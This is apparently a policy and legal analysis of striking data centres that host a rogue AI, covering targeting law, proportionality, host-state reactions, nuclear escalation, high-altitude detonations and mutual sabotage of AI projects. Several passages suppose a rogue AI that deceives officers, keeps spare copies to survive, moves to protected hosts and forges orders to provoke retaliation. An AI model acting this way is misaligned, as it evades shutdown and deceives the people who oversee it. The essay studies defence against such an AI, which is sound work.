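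The test applies to individual buildings, not to companies. Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* examines this problem in Ukraine's campaign against the warehouses of a Russian online retailer. Amazon's contract to sell cloud services to the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a lawful target, and neither does a place on Iran's list of 18 companies. The United States generally requires companies that store its government's data to keep it in the country or on American bases, so the Gulf sites were less likely to have held sensitive American files.

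If there is doubt, the attacker must presume that a building is civilian. An attack "to identify the role" of a data centre conflicts with this rule, because the attacker has to establish the role first. Moffet and Travers call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Just Security says more cautiously that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but that the public record does not settle the question. The cautious answer is better supported because, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* points out, outsiders seldom know everything an attacker knew. But nothing Iran has published would overcome the presumption that the sites were civilian.

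Retaliation does not make a building a military objective either. The Guards described their July attack as a response to American air strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. President Zelensky said of the strikes on Russian data centres, "We always respond in kind." Either target might still have qualified as a military objective because of what its machines were doing.

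Economic damage is a more contested justification for a strike. A CNN analysis, published by Egypt Independent as *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), describes Iran's strategy as countering military strength with economic pain. Most states do not count economic pain as a military advantage, but the United States accepts attacks on some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports.

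### Whether a rogue AI's computing is military action

If the rogue AI is still legally part of a state's armed forces, its computers contribute to military action just as a headquarters would. An AI acting alone is harder to fit into the rules, which assume that military action belongs to a party to the conflict. If the only conflict is between the striking state and the host, a strict lawyer could argue that only the host's military action counts. Because the AI is not working for the host, the data centre would then be a civilian object, even while the AI prepared a nuclear launch from inside it.

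That result is hard to accept. Article 52(2) refers to "military action" without specifying whose, and aiming a nuclear weapon is military action in the ordinary sense. It seems better to judge the AI's computing by what it does. But no court has ruled on this, and a host that rejected the strike could reasonably make the strict argument.

Even on the broader reading, some of what the AI runs would not be a lawful target. The table is based on the assumption that an AI's own acts can count as military action.

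| What the machines are doing | Likely status of the site |
|---|---|
| Preparing a launch, or deceiving the officers who could order one | Military objective, if disabling it would hinder the AI |
| Holding a spare copy, ready to take over | Arguable, if there is firm evidence of the plan |
| Earning money to pay for the AI's servers | Civilian on the majority view, arguable on the American one |
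| Nothing for the AI now, though it was trained there | Civilian |

The last row could rule out the most obvious target, the data centre where the rogue AI was trained. The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, a similar question about an Amazon site in Indiana where Anthropic trained its Claude model. The American military had reportedly used Claude in its air campaign against Iran. Kalpouzos said that past training does not make a site a target, though current training for military use could. A government that bombed the data centre where a rogue AI was trained, after the AI had moved out, would be attacking a civilian object.

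The striking state might know that the AI is in one of two neighbouring buildings but not which one. If it destroys both, it is certain to hit the AI and also to destroy a building that the AI was not using. Just Security treats doubt as a matter of degree, to be weighed against the value of the attack and the harm if the attacker is wrong. A nuclear threat would therefore excuse more uncertainty than an ordinary one, but an even chance for each building is very far from knowing that either is a military objective. The state would have a much stronger case for asking the host to cut power to both.

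### How copies elsewhere reduce the advantage

Just Security argues that destroying one of several data centres that hold the same military data still gives a definite advantage, but a small one, so it justifies less harm to civilians. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says instead that the assessment of advantage must ignore backups. This makes some sense, because an army could otherwise make its data centres immune from attack by building spares.

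For a rogue AI, though, backups may matter more than anything else. If a surviving copy can order a launch just as quickly, destroying another copy achieves at most a delay. A delay can still be a definite advantage if it gives the weapons' owner time to disconnect them. If the extra time has no use, the purpose of the attack is hard to identify.

The Gulf strikes support this concern. The drones put buildings out of action for more than six months, but many of the affected businesses were running again within days on machines in other countries. An AI that had prepared for an attack could presumably move much faster than those businesses did. Spare capacity limits such moves. An analyst quoted in *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) said that Yandex could shift work to its other data centres, but not if the attacks continued. An AI that needs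 thousands of machines at once would face the same problem, but a single copy would not.

Several states, including Britain and Germany, declared on joining Additional Protocol I that military advantage means the advantage expected from an attack as a whole. Under that reading, a state that acted against every site at once could count the result of the entire operation, even if no single strike would stop the AI. It could not count any advantage from sites it meant to leave alone, such as the rival's in the invented example.

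### A building that serves civilians as well

A rogue AI would probably rent a small part of a commercial building. Suppose it uses 20 of 1,000 racks, and other customers use the rest. On the prevailing view, the whole building becomes a military objective once any part of it qualifies as one. Governments disagree about whether damage to the other 980 racks still counts when an attacker decides how much harm is acceptable.

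The United States and Israel say that an attacker need not count damage to the civilian parts of a building, at least when it cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. The ICRC says that the attacker must count that damage and try to limit it. The striking state could therefore leave the loss of the 980 civilian racks out of its assessment under the American and Israeli view, but would have to justify it by the advantage it expected under the ICRC's. Both views require it to count harm to staff and people nearby, and damage to neighbouring civilian buildings.

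The ICRC's position suits this case better. The other customers did not choose to share a building with the AI and probably could not have known they did. Ignoring their losses would also remove much of the reason to look for a less destructive method. In practice the difference may be small, because the threat of a nuclear explosion can justify destroying a lot of hardware under either position.

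Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that a missile cannot separate military servers from civilian ones, so an attack on a shared data centre may be indiscriminate even if an army is using it. But if the whole building is a military objective, a missile aimed at it would be hitting a lawful target, so their concern fits better under proportionality. SMEX argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all. That is a policy proposal, because existing law contains no list of protected buildings, and calling something "critical" or "essential" does not change its status, as a later article in Just Security explains.

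### Hospitals, banks and payments

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. It also includes foreseeable indirect effects, so a striking state must consider patients who would die because a hospital lost its records or systems.

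Disruption to banking and payments counts for less. Just Security gives the example of people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts, which is an inconvenience unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Losing card payments for a few hours would therefore hardly matter legally, but losing them for several weeks might. Lawyers have not settled whether a computer system's loss of function counts as damage, or whether destroying civilian data counts as destroying property. Moffet and Travers also raise disruption to water supply and desalination, a serious concern in the Gulf, where many people depend on desalinated water.

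A nuclear threat can outweigh a great deal of this harm, but only to the extent that the strike reduces the threat. Suppose an outage would kill about 50 patients, and the AI is threatening a city of a million people. If the strike lowers the chance of the city's destruction by one percentage point, it saves 10,000 lives on average, so it appears justified even though it probably won't work. But the law requires a concrete advantage, and an estimate of one percentage point about a system nobody has observed could easily be wrong. If destroying the site might provoke a launch, the strike could even increase the danger to the city.

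The striking state may also know little about who depends on the data centre, because cloud companies seldom reveal which customers are at which site. This is another reason to speak to the host government and the operator before attacking.

### Precautions before and during a strike

An attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. If a network operation or a power cut would stop the AI as reliably as a missile, the attacker should use that instead. A power cut can still kill patients if a hospital depends on the servers, so the attacker should consider proportionality even without a missile strike.

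The attacker must warn civilians of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning could give the AI time to copy itself, so the striking state might choose an hour when few people are at work, or have the host empty the building on an ordinary pretext. The technicians are civilians, and they would not become targets by keeping a customer's machines running without knowing what the machines do.

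In an armed conflict, the host state must also do what it feasibly can to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. UNIDIR asks whether this requires states to keep military and civilian computing in separate buildings, and Moffet and Travers argue that it does. South Korea already keeps sensitive defence data in a dedicated centre. Such separation helps less against a rogue AI, which rents machines without revealing what it is and might deliberately choose a building full of hospital systems. The striking state would still have to weigh the harm to patients, because civilians keep their legal protection even when an opponent uses them as cover.

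Hospitals can reduce the danger by keeping working backups in another region and with another company. After the first Yandex strike, the owner of a Russian dating app with 8,000 users could not reach his backup database because it was also in Yandex's cloud.

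## Judging whether the host would treat the strike as war

Even if a single missile legally starts an armed conflict, the host may choose only to protest. Nobody has bombed a data centre to stop a rogue AI, so a government trying to predict the host's response has to look at how countries have reacted to attacks on other targets on their soil.

### Eight attacks since 1981

In the first four cases below, the attacker targeted rebels, terrorists or political leaders who did not belong to the host state. In the other four, the targets included the host's own nuclear programme.

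| Attack | Target | Deaths on the host's soil | Warning to the host | Host's response | Time until it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia in Ecuador, March 2008 | Rebel camp | About 25 | None | Cut relations, sent troops to the border | 6 days, but ambassadors returned only after more than two years |
| United States in Pakistan, May 2011 | Osama bin Laden | 5 | None | Protested, sent American trainers home | No fighting |
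| Iran in Pakistan, January 2024 | Militant group | 2, according to Pakistan | None | Recalled its ambassador, bombed militants in Iran | 3 days, and ambassadors returned after 10 |
| Israel in Qatar, September 2025 | Hamas leaders | 6 | None before the explosions, according to Qatar | Protested, hosted an emergency summit | 20 days |
| Israel in Iraq, June 1981 | Osirak reactor | 11 | None | Complained to the Security Council | No fighting |
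| Israel in Syria, September 2007 | Al-Kibar reactor | None confirmed | None | Denied it was a reactor, demolished the remains | No fighting |
| Israel and the United States in Iran, June 2025 | Nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders, scientists | More than 1,000 | None before the first strikes | Fired missiles at Israel and an American base | 12 days |
| United States and Israel in Iran, from February 2026 | Leaders, military and nuclear sites | 3,375 to 7,650, depending on who is counting | Public threats, but no notice | Attacked countries across the region, closed the Strait of Hormuz | Unsettled after nine months |

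In five of the eight cases, the host used no force. Pakistan hit back once in 2024, and Iran fought in both of its cases. Eight famous cases cannot give a probability of war, but some are similar enough to compare.

### Rebels and terrorists on the host's soil

On 1 March 2008 Colombian forces bombed a camp of the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a rebel army, about two miles inside Ecuador, killing Raúl Reyes, a top FARC commander. Colombia had not notified Ecuador (Alsema, 2009, *Ecuadorean president meets with OAS secretary general over ties with Colombia*). President Álvaro Uribe then told Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, that Colombian troops had been chasing rebels who fired on them. Correa soon concluded that the rebels had been asleep. He accused Uribe of lying and called the raid a "planned air attack" (Los Angeles Times, *Border incursion was Colombian gamble*).

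Correa expelled Colombia's ambassador on 2 March and cut relations the next day, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis in the Andes*. Ecuador sent troops to its border. Venezuela did the same, though it had not been attacked, according to *Colombia Ecuador crisis over, leaders say* (Alsema, 2008). The Organization of American States reaffirmed that no state may use force on another's territory "on any grounds whatsoever" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Colombia crisis appears to be easing*, 2008), which leaves no exception for strikes on terrorists or on an AI.

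The crisis ended on 7 March at a summit of Latin American leaders, where Uribe apologised and promised not to do it again, according to ALAI's *Latin America condemns Colombia for invasion to Ecuador*. The Better Evidence Project, at George Mason University, credits such regional meetings with preventing a war. Nobody can know whether Ecuador would have fought, but the apology clearly helped. Even so, the two countries did not agree to send ambassadors again until late 2010, according to Colombia Reports.

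Pakistan was the host in two of the eight cases, and it responded very differently to each. In May 2011 American commandos killed bin Laden and four other people in the garrison town of Abbottabad. Pakistan's parliament condemned the raid, and the government sent home many of the American military trainers in the country, but its armed forces did not retaliate. The army also had to explain why bin Laden had been living near its military academy, which made it awkward to protest strongly.

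On 16 January 2024 Iran fired missiles and drones at Jaish al-Adl, a militant group that attacks Iran from Pakistani territory. Pakistan said two children died. Two days later it bombed what it called separatist hideouts in Iran, where officials reported at least nine deaths. The next day the two countries' foreign ministers agreed to calm the situation. Pakistan's choice of target made the exchange easier to end, because its strike roughly matched Iran's and neither country had attacked the other's armed forces.

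Pakistan had nuclear weapons on both occasions, so having them does not by itself determine how a host reacts. But one attacker, Iran, was a neighbour of comparable strength, while the other, the United States, was far stronger and was giving Pakistan a great deal of aid.

Qatar had even less chance of defeating its attacker. On 9 September 2025 Israeli aircraft bombed a residential complex in Doha where Hamas's leaders were discussing an American ceasefire proposal. The leaders survived, but six people died, including a Qatari security officer. Qatar called the attack state terrorism and hosted a summit of Arab and Islamic states six days later. On 29 September Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu expressed regret and promised not to violate Qatar's sovereignty again. Qatar then went back to helping negotiate an end to the war in Gaza.

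### The host's own nuclear programme

Iraq and Syria did not retaliate at the time when Israel bombed their reactors, though a government might be expected to react more strongly when it loses something of its own. The Osirak raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Iraq was already fighting Iran and could hardly have fought another war as well. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in revenge, and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help, but neither showed much interest. Iraq did fire missiles at Dimona ten years later, during the 1991 Gulf War, but they missed.

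Before Israel destroyed Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007, the Israeli prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Fuhrmann recounts that Bush thought the bombing would be easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel then attacked without either and faced very little blowback. Syria bulldozed the site instead of displaying the damage. Bush may still have been right about an American attack, which would have been harder to keep quiet, but the episode shows that a careful government can overestimate a host's reaction as well as underestimate it.

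Iran reacted very differently when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites, missile forces and senior commanders on 13 June 2025, and fired missiles at Israel the same day. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Although Iran was already at war with Israel, it chose a limited reply to this limited American attack. It attacked Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, but gave notice beforehand, and nobody died. A ceasefire followed within a day.

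The United States and Israel began the 2026 war by killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. This time Iran's response, which included the strikes on Amazon's data centres, was far less restrained. The United States and Iran signed an agreement in June that was meant to end the war (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026), but the fighting resumed in July. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 23 November that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at first. On 4 December Iran's top security official said that seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz were not negotiable (CBS News, *Live Updates*).

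The 2026 war is a poor model for an attack on one or two data centres, because the Iranian government had reason to think it was fighting for survival and so had little to gain from restraint. But the war does show what a host may do if it believes a strike is the first step towards overthrowing its government.

### What moves a host towards force

A host will find restraint harder if a strike kills its own people, especially soldiers. No Pakistani soldier died in the raid at Abbottabad. Six months later, in November 2011, NATO aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at two posts near the Afghan border. Pakistan closed NATO's supply route through its territory for seven months, until Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, said the United States was sorry. Both incidents involved largely the same governments and the same war, but the airstrike did more damage to relations than the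 raid, even though the raid was deliberate and the soldiers were killed by mistake.

Deaths only partly explain whether a host treats a strike as war. Iraq did not retaliate for Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor, which killed ten of its soldiers. But deaths are one of the few factors a striking state can partly control. Data centres employ few people for their size, so a well-timed strike might kill nobody.

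Publicity is much harder to control. Israel's silence about al-Kibar allowed Syria to pretend nothing important had happened. A host could not do that after a strike on a commercial data centre, because thousands of customers would notice the outage within minutes and photographs of the fire would soon be online. Once the public knows, a government may feel it has to be seen to respond. The striking state could at least avoid boasting, and its letter to the Security Council could praise the host's past cooperation and call the host a victim of the AI.

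Colombia took the opposite approach in 2008. It accused Correa of supporting the FARC, citing files from laptops its forces had seized in the camp. Correa eventually agreed to review some of this evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colombia, Ecuador end their standoff*, but by then the accusation had given him a second reason to be angry. If a striking state has evidence that officials in the host country helped the AI, it may be wiser to raise the matter later and in private.

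A host can retaliate with much more than its air force. Pakistan controlled a road that NATO needed, and Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Fuhrmann had listed that closure as a possible response to an attack on Iran more than a decade before it happened. A country hosting the AI's data centres could seize the striking state's other property, cut off its companies or expel its forces from local bases. A small country that could not win a battle might find any of these options attractive.

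Losing something valuable does not seem to be enough, on its own, to make a host fight. Iraq and Syria lost expensive projects and did not retaliate. Iran did, perhaps because the attack on it was larger. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, so Israel could finish in a single night, whereas Iran had many. A host that believes the attack is over can accept the loss, but if it expects more attacks, retaliating may be its best chance of stopping them.

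A host could also have more at stake in a data centre than Ecuador had in the FARC's jungle camp. Ecuador said it did not want the FARC there, and nobody in its government lost money when the camp burned. A host may have invested billions in its data centre and built its economic plans around it. Compensation could cover the buildings, but it is less likely to reassure foreign companies deciding whether to build there again.

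### Allies' guarantees to the host

If another country has promised to defend the host, that country's reaction matters too. On the day Netanyahu expressed regret for the Doha attack, President Trump signed an executive order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*. Under the order, the United States regards any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to its own peace and security. The United States promises to respond with lawful and appropriate measures, including military ones if necessary.

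A large data centre could easily count as critical infrastructure. A third country that bombed one in Qatar to stop a rogue AI might therefore face a US response, whatever the Qatari government thought of the strike. That response could be limited to a diplomatic protest, but the striking state could not be sure of that beforehand.

Jewish Insider (2025) compares Trump's executive order on Qatar to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. The comparison is useful, but the order is easier to abandon. CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* notes that the order was unprecedented for an Arab country, but that the next president could easily reverse it. The order did not prevent Iran from attacking Qatar in 2026, but the United States was already at war with Iran by then, so the attack is weak evidence of whether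 the order would deter anyone else.

Security guarantees have become more common in the Gulf since the Doha attack. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed a mutual defence pact eight days after it, although they had been discussing one for some time. In August 2026 they signed another with Turkey, and on 29 November Pakistan said it was sending troops to Saudi Arabia, according to *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a roundup of press reports. A government thinking of striking a data centre in Saudi Arabia would now have to consider how Pakistan, a nuclear power, would react.

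Guarantors can also restrain a host from retaliating. Qatar had less need to retaliate because it could get an expression of regret and a security guarantee through the United States, which had influence over Israel. Libya's plan made no progress in 1981, partly because the Soviet Union was not interested. A striking state should therefore try to convince the host's guarantor as well as the host, preferably before the attack if it can do so without alerting the AI. This is simplest when the striking state is itself the guarantor, though the host may then feel betrayed and look for another protector.

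### Fuhrmann and Kreps's study of attacks on nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled every case they identified from 1941 to 2000 in which one state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically which conditions made states more likely to strike or seriously consider it.

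States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, if they had previously fought the other state, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about international condemnation appeared to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough.

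In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's original data and code and reproduced their estimate for previous conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate nearly three times its standard error would rarely arise by chance. But rerunning the same data and code could not show whether the data were complete or the statistical model was appropriate.

For someone planning a strike, the study's main limitation is that it explains why states attack, not how their targets respond. Its finding about retaliation means only that fear of it has not reliably stopped attackers, and the retaliation itself could still be severe.

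That finding is also hard to reconcile with the history Fuhrmann describes. The United States considered bombing China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but refrained partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. India planned to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but held back partly for fear that "the international community would condemn us". Fuhrmann acknowledges that many such considerations were not significant in the statistical tests.

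How the cases are grouped may explain part of this. If an analysis groups attacks with abandoned plans, India's decision not to bomb Kahuta counts as evidence of willingness to attack, and the results don't show the fear that stopped India. Signorino and Tarar (2006) identify a more general problem with statistical studies of deterrence. Each government acts on what it expects the other to do, but researchers have usually used standard models that leave this out.

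### Why the record understates the risk

The table has a selection bias because governments mostly attack where they expect no serious retaliation. The cases in which they expected a war, such as China, North Korea and Kahuta, are missing because the attacks never happened. Fuhrmann thinks a war between India and Pakistan would have been possible, and perhaps likely, if India had attacked Kahuta.

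An invented calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 20 possible hosts. Ten are weak or forgiving, and each would respond to a strike with force with probability 0.1. The other ten would do so with probability 0.8. Attackers can usually tell them apart, so they strike eight of the first ten and only two of the second. The expected number of violent responses is

$$8 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.4$$

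A historian who looked only at the ten strikes would conclude that about 24 per cent of hosts fight back, but the average for all 20 hosts is 45 per cent.

A government facing a rogue AI cannot choose which country hosts it. The AI's machines might be anywhere with suitable chips, including countries that no sensible government would otherwise attack. An AI that understood this could make a strike more dangerous by moving to a country likely to fight back or one with a powerful protector. In the invented calculation, the AI would choose one of the ten hosts with a probability of 0.8.

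Past cases are also biased in the other direction, because states tend to attack nuclear programmes in countries they have fought before, as Fuhrmann and Kreps found. Such a country already sees the attacker as an enemy and may be keener to hit back than a neutral host. Iran's reaction in 2025 followed decades of hostility with Israel, so it is a poor guide to how a country on good trading terms with the striking state would respond.

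It is hard to say how far the two biases cancel out. For a small, friendly host with no guarantor, the record may be roughly right or even too pessimistic. It is probably too optimistic for a strong or well-protected country, because attackers have mostly left such countries alone.

### A shared danger or a pretext

A strike on a rogue AI might draw a milder reaction from the host than any of the strikes in the table did. Iraq wanted its reactor, and Qatar had agreed to host Hamas's leaders, but few governments would want a nuclear-armed AI that nobody controls. The AI might also be targeting the host's own cities. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players were ready to confront China when they thought it was the attacker, but wanted to work with China once they blamed a rogue AI. A host's leaders might change their minds in the same way once they believed that the strike was aimed at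 a rogue AI.

The host would also have less reason to retaliate. States often retaliate to deter further attacks, but if the strike destroys the AI, the striking state has no reason to attack again. The host can then demand an apology and compensation without having to prove its toughness. This argument is weaker if copies of the AI may survive, or if the host worries that other countries will cite rogue AIs as a pretext for bombing data centres.

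Whether the host would treat the strike as war depends on whether it believed that the AI existed and was out of control. Governments have good reason to doubt such claims. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that inspectors never found. The evidence against the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan looked much weaker after missiles had destroyed it. A claim about software would be even harder to check.

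The striking state would also have an obvious ulterior motive, because destroying a data centre would slow a competitor's AI industry. A host that was trying to build such an industry might reasonably suspect that the rogue AI was an excuse to destroy its newest data centre. That suspicion would be stronger if the strike also hit air defences or government networks.

The AI could encourage these suspicions. It might send the host forged orders describing the strike as the opening of an invasion, or spread the same story among the host's public. The striking state would then have to ask the host to trust its evidence over documents that looked just as real.

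A striking state can make it less plausible that the AI is a pretext. It could first shut down machines at home that the AI might use, at its own companies' expense. If the target building belongs to one of its own companies, it has less to gain commercially and should make sure the host knows this. It could also invite the host's engineers, and experts from a country both sides trust, to examine whatever is left. None of this would prove that the AI was real, but a government that was lying would find these steps expensive or risky.

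The host's suspicion that the rogue AI is a pretext seems the stronger consideration when the host gets no evidence before the attack. Its ministers would have only hours to decide how to respond, and they could verify a foreign missile strike on their soil much more easily than a rogue AI. If investigators confirm the attacker's account a month later, that may help restore relations, but it would come too late to prevent retaliation.

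### How the ally and the neutral host might react

The same evidence can persuade a friend and leave a stranger in doubt. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, the ally in the invented example thinks the striking state's story is as likely to be true as false, while the neutral host gives it one chance in ten. Both then see evidence that would be 20 times as likely to turn up if the story were true as if it were false. By Bayes' rule, each government should multiply its odds by 20:

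$$\text{Ally: } 1:1 \rightarrow 20:1 \qquad \text{Neutral host: } 1:9 \rightarrow 20:9$$

The ally is now about 95 per cent sure that the story is true, and the neutral host about 69 per cent. If forgery is a real possibility, the evidence might be only three times as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false, instead of 20 times. The ally would then be 75 per cent sure and the neutral host only 25 per cent. A government that thinks the story is probably false will also think that it has probably been the victim of aggression.

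The ally is expected to shut down its own three sites, so the plan includes no strike on its territory. It could resent a strike if the shutdown failed and the striking state attacked without asking again. The table has no close parallel, because governments hardly ever bomb their allies on purpose. Fuhrmann calls such attacks on nuclear facilities exceedingly unlikely. Pakistan's closure of the supply route in 2011 is probably the best guide. An ally that depends on the striking state for protection is unlikely to fight it, but it could close its bases and airspace. If the striking state needed those bases to reach the neutral host's two sites that same night, the closure could ruin the operation.

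The neutral host's position is closer to Ecuador's or Qatar's, since the AI is not its own project. If the host is weaker than the striking state and nobody dies, it will probably recall its ambassador, go to the Security Council and demand an apology and compensation. It might also seize the striking state's property. An armed reply becomes more likely if the two countries are of similar strength, as Iran and Pakistan were, or if the strike kills the host's soldiers or police. The host might then pick a similar target, such as a data centre in the striking state, and both governments would need to recognise that as a stopping point for the exchange to end there.

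A second attack would be more dangerous than the first. If the AI needs only two sites, the strike on the neutral country has to disable both of the sites there. The earlier estimate put the probability of that at 0.81, which leaves a 19 per cent chance of failure. If the strike failed, the striking state would have to either leave the AI able to use the weapons or bomb a country it had just told, perhaps in good faith, that the attack was over. It would do better to limit its promise to attacking nothing but those two buildings, and to use the time before any second strike to ask the host again to cut the power.

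## When the host is a nuclear-armed rival

In the invented example, the sixth site is in a nuclear-armed rival country, and an AI that needs only one site can survive there unless the strike includes that site. Including it could start a nuclear war between the two governments, even though both wanted the AI gone.

Ukraine's drone attacks on Yandex are the closest precedent, since Russia has nuclear weapons and did not use them. Ukrainian drones had also damaged a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days and then stopped. So nuclear powers can suffer serious conventional attacks without responding with nuclear weapons. But Russia was already at war with Ukraine, and Pakistan had been expecting India to attack, whereas a strike on a rogue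 AI might come in peacetime, without an existing dispute to explain it.

### What the rival would see

Early-warning satellites can detect a large missile's exhaust soon after launch, and radar tracking later gives a rough idea of where it will land. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and for much of that time the rival would not know whether it was heading for a data centre or the capital. No sensor could show whether the warhead was nuclear.

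In 2006 the Bush administration asked Congress for money to put conventional warheads on Trident missiles, which are launched from submarines and normally carry nuclear warheads. Congress declined to fund the plan, largely because it feared Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

The flight path can alarm other countries too. A missile fired from the American Midwest at China would normally fly over the Arctic and then Russia. Russian officers would see it coming towards them and have to trust that it would pass over Russia.

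A small attack is less likely to look like the start of a nuclear war, because a country trying to destroy its rival's weapons would normally fire many missiles at once. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would be much larger. The rival in the example might similarly decide that a strike on one site was too small to be the start of a nuclear war. But it could also mistake one or two missiles for an attempt to kill its leaders.

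The striking state's other preparations could undo the advantage of a small attack. A government facing nuclear blackmail would want to put its own forces on alert and move its leaders to safety, which would look to the rival like preparation for war.

Cruise missiles and aircraft are less likely than a ballistic missile to set off a nuclear alarm, but they may arrive with little warning, leaving the host to wonder what else it had missed. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, killing nobody. India took two days to admit the mistake, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. This is only partly reassuring, because a strike on a data centre would be deliberate and use live warheads, and the host could not blame a malfunction.

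### Computers and power that also serve the military

A strike could hit the building that houses the AI and still damage something the rival needs for its defence. The building might also process warning data or carry military messages, and its power station might supply a command centre too. Strategists call this entanglement. The striking state might not know about these connections, and the rival would be reluctant to reveal them.

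Russia's published nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, lists conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. They include reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia, and an attack on critical state or military sites that would disrupt its nuclear response. A ballistic missile fired at a Russian data centre could meet the first condition while still in flight and the second when it hit. The American policy of 2018 likewise said the United States might consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems.

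China says it will never use nuclear weapons first. Under that promise, a conventional strike on a Chinese data centre would not justify a nuclear reply. But the promise is less reassuring if the missile could be carrying a nuclear warhead, or if its target helps control China's nuclear forces.

These policies leave leaders free to hold back, as Russia did after Ukraine damaged its radar, but they show which targets matter most. If the AI is in a building that also serves the rival's nuclear command, the striking state has a strong reason to let the rival's engineers deal with the AI, because they would know which machines must keep running.

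### Nuclear detonations at high altitude

If the AI had spread too widely for anyone to find every site, a government might consider disabling electronics across a whole region. A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage equipment on the ground. Vermeer (2025) assessed this option for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*.

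He estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Each one produces a strong field over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering that area of about 8 million square kilometres would take about 80. He derived the coverage from a figure in a 2010 technical report, so the estimate gives only a sense of scale. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between detonations, and how much time is unknown. A rival would therefore see one nuclear explosion after another without knowing when they would end.

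Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse's field strength to about a tenth, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The pulse might do more harm to the electricity grid. That could cut power to the AI, but it would also cut power to hospitals, water systems and the people fighting the AI.

Vermeer says the option would be viable only if the pulse did enough damage, enough suitable weapons were available, the AI suffered more than humanity did, and other nuclear powers did not retaliate massively. He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would be met. He warns that without communication between governments and credible signals of intent, the operation "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike".

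His paper is exploratory and concerns an AI that threatens all of humanity. If a government knows where the AI is, he prefers measures such as cutting the power to a group of data centres. There is no good case for using high-altitude detonations against six known sites. Using them against an AI that has spread everywhere would require the cooperation of other nuclear powers, and governments that could agree on this could probably agree on something less destructive first.

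### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for attacking a rival's AI infrastructure concerns projects that the rival still controls. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power will let another gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rivals have a reason to sabotage a superintelligence project before it is finished, because its owner could use the AI to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

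*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, for a standoff in which each country holds back because it expects the others to disable any AI project that goes too far. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this standoff, because AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage. Burying a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

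Their escalation ladder starts with espionage and moves up through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres or power plants. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to explain the ladder to one another, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

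In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the lower steps, sabotage and cyberattacks, will remain available. Companies and governments will probably guard their most important AI projects much better than they do now, and could use AI to find and repair weaknesses. If sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, only the threat of missiles remains. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous AI in a particular data centre might then fire missiles at the data centre and risk nuclear war.

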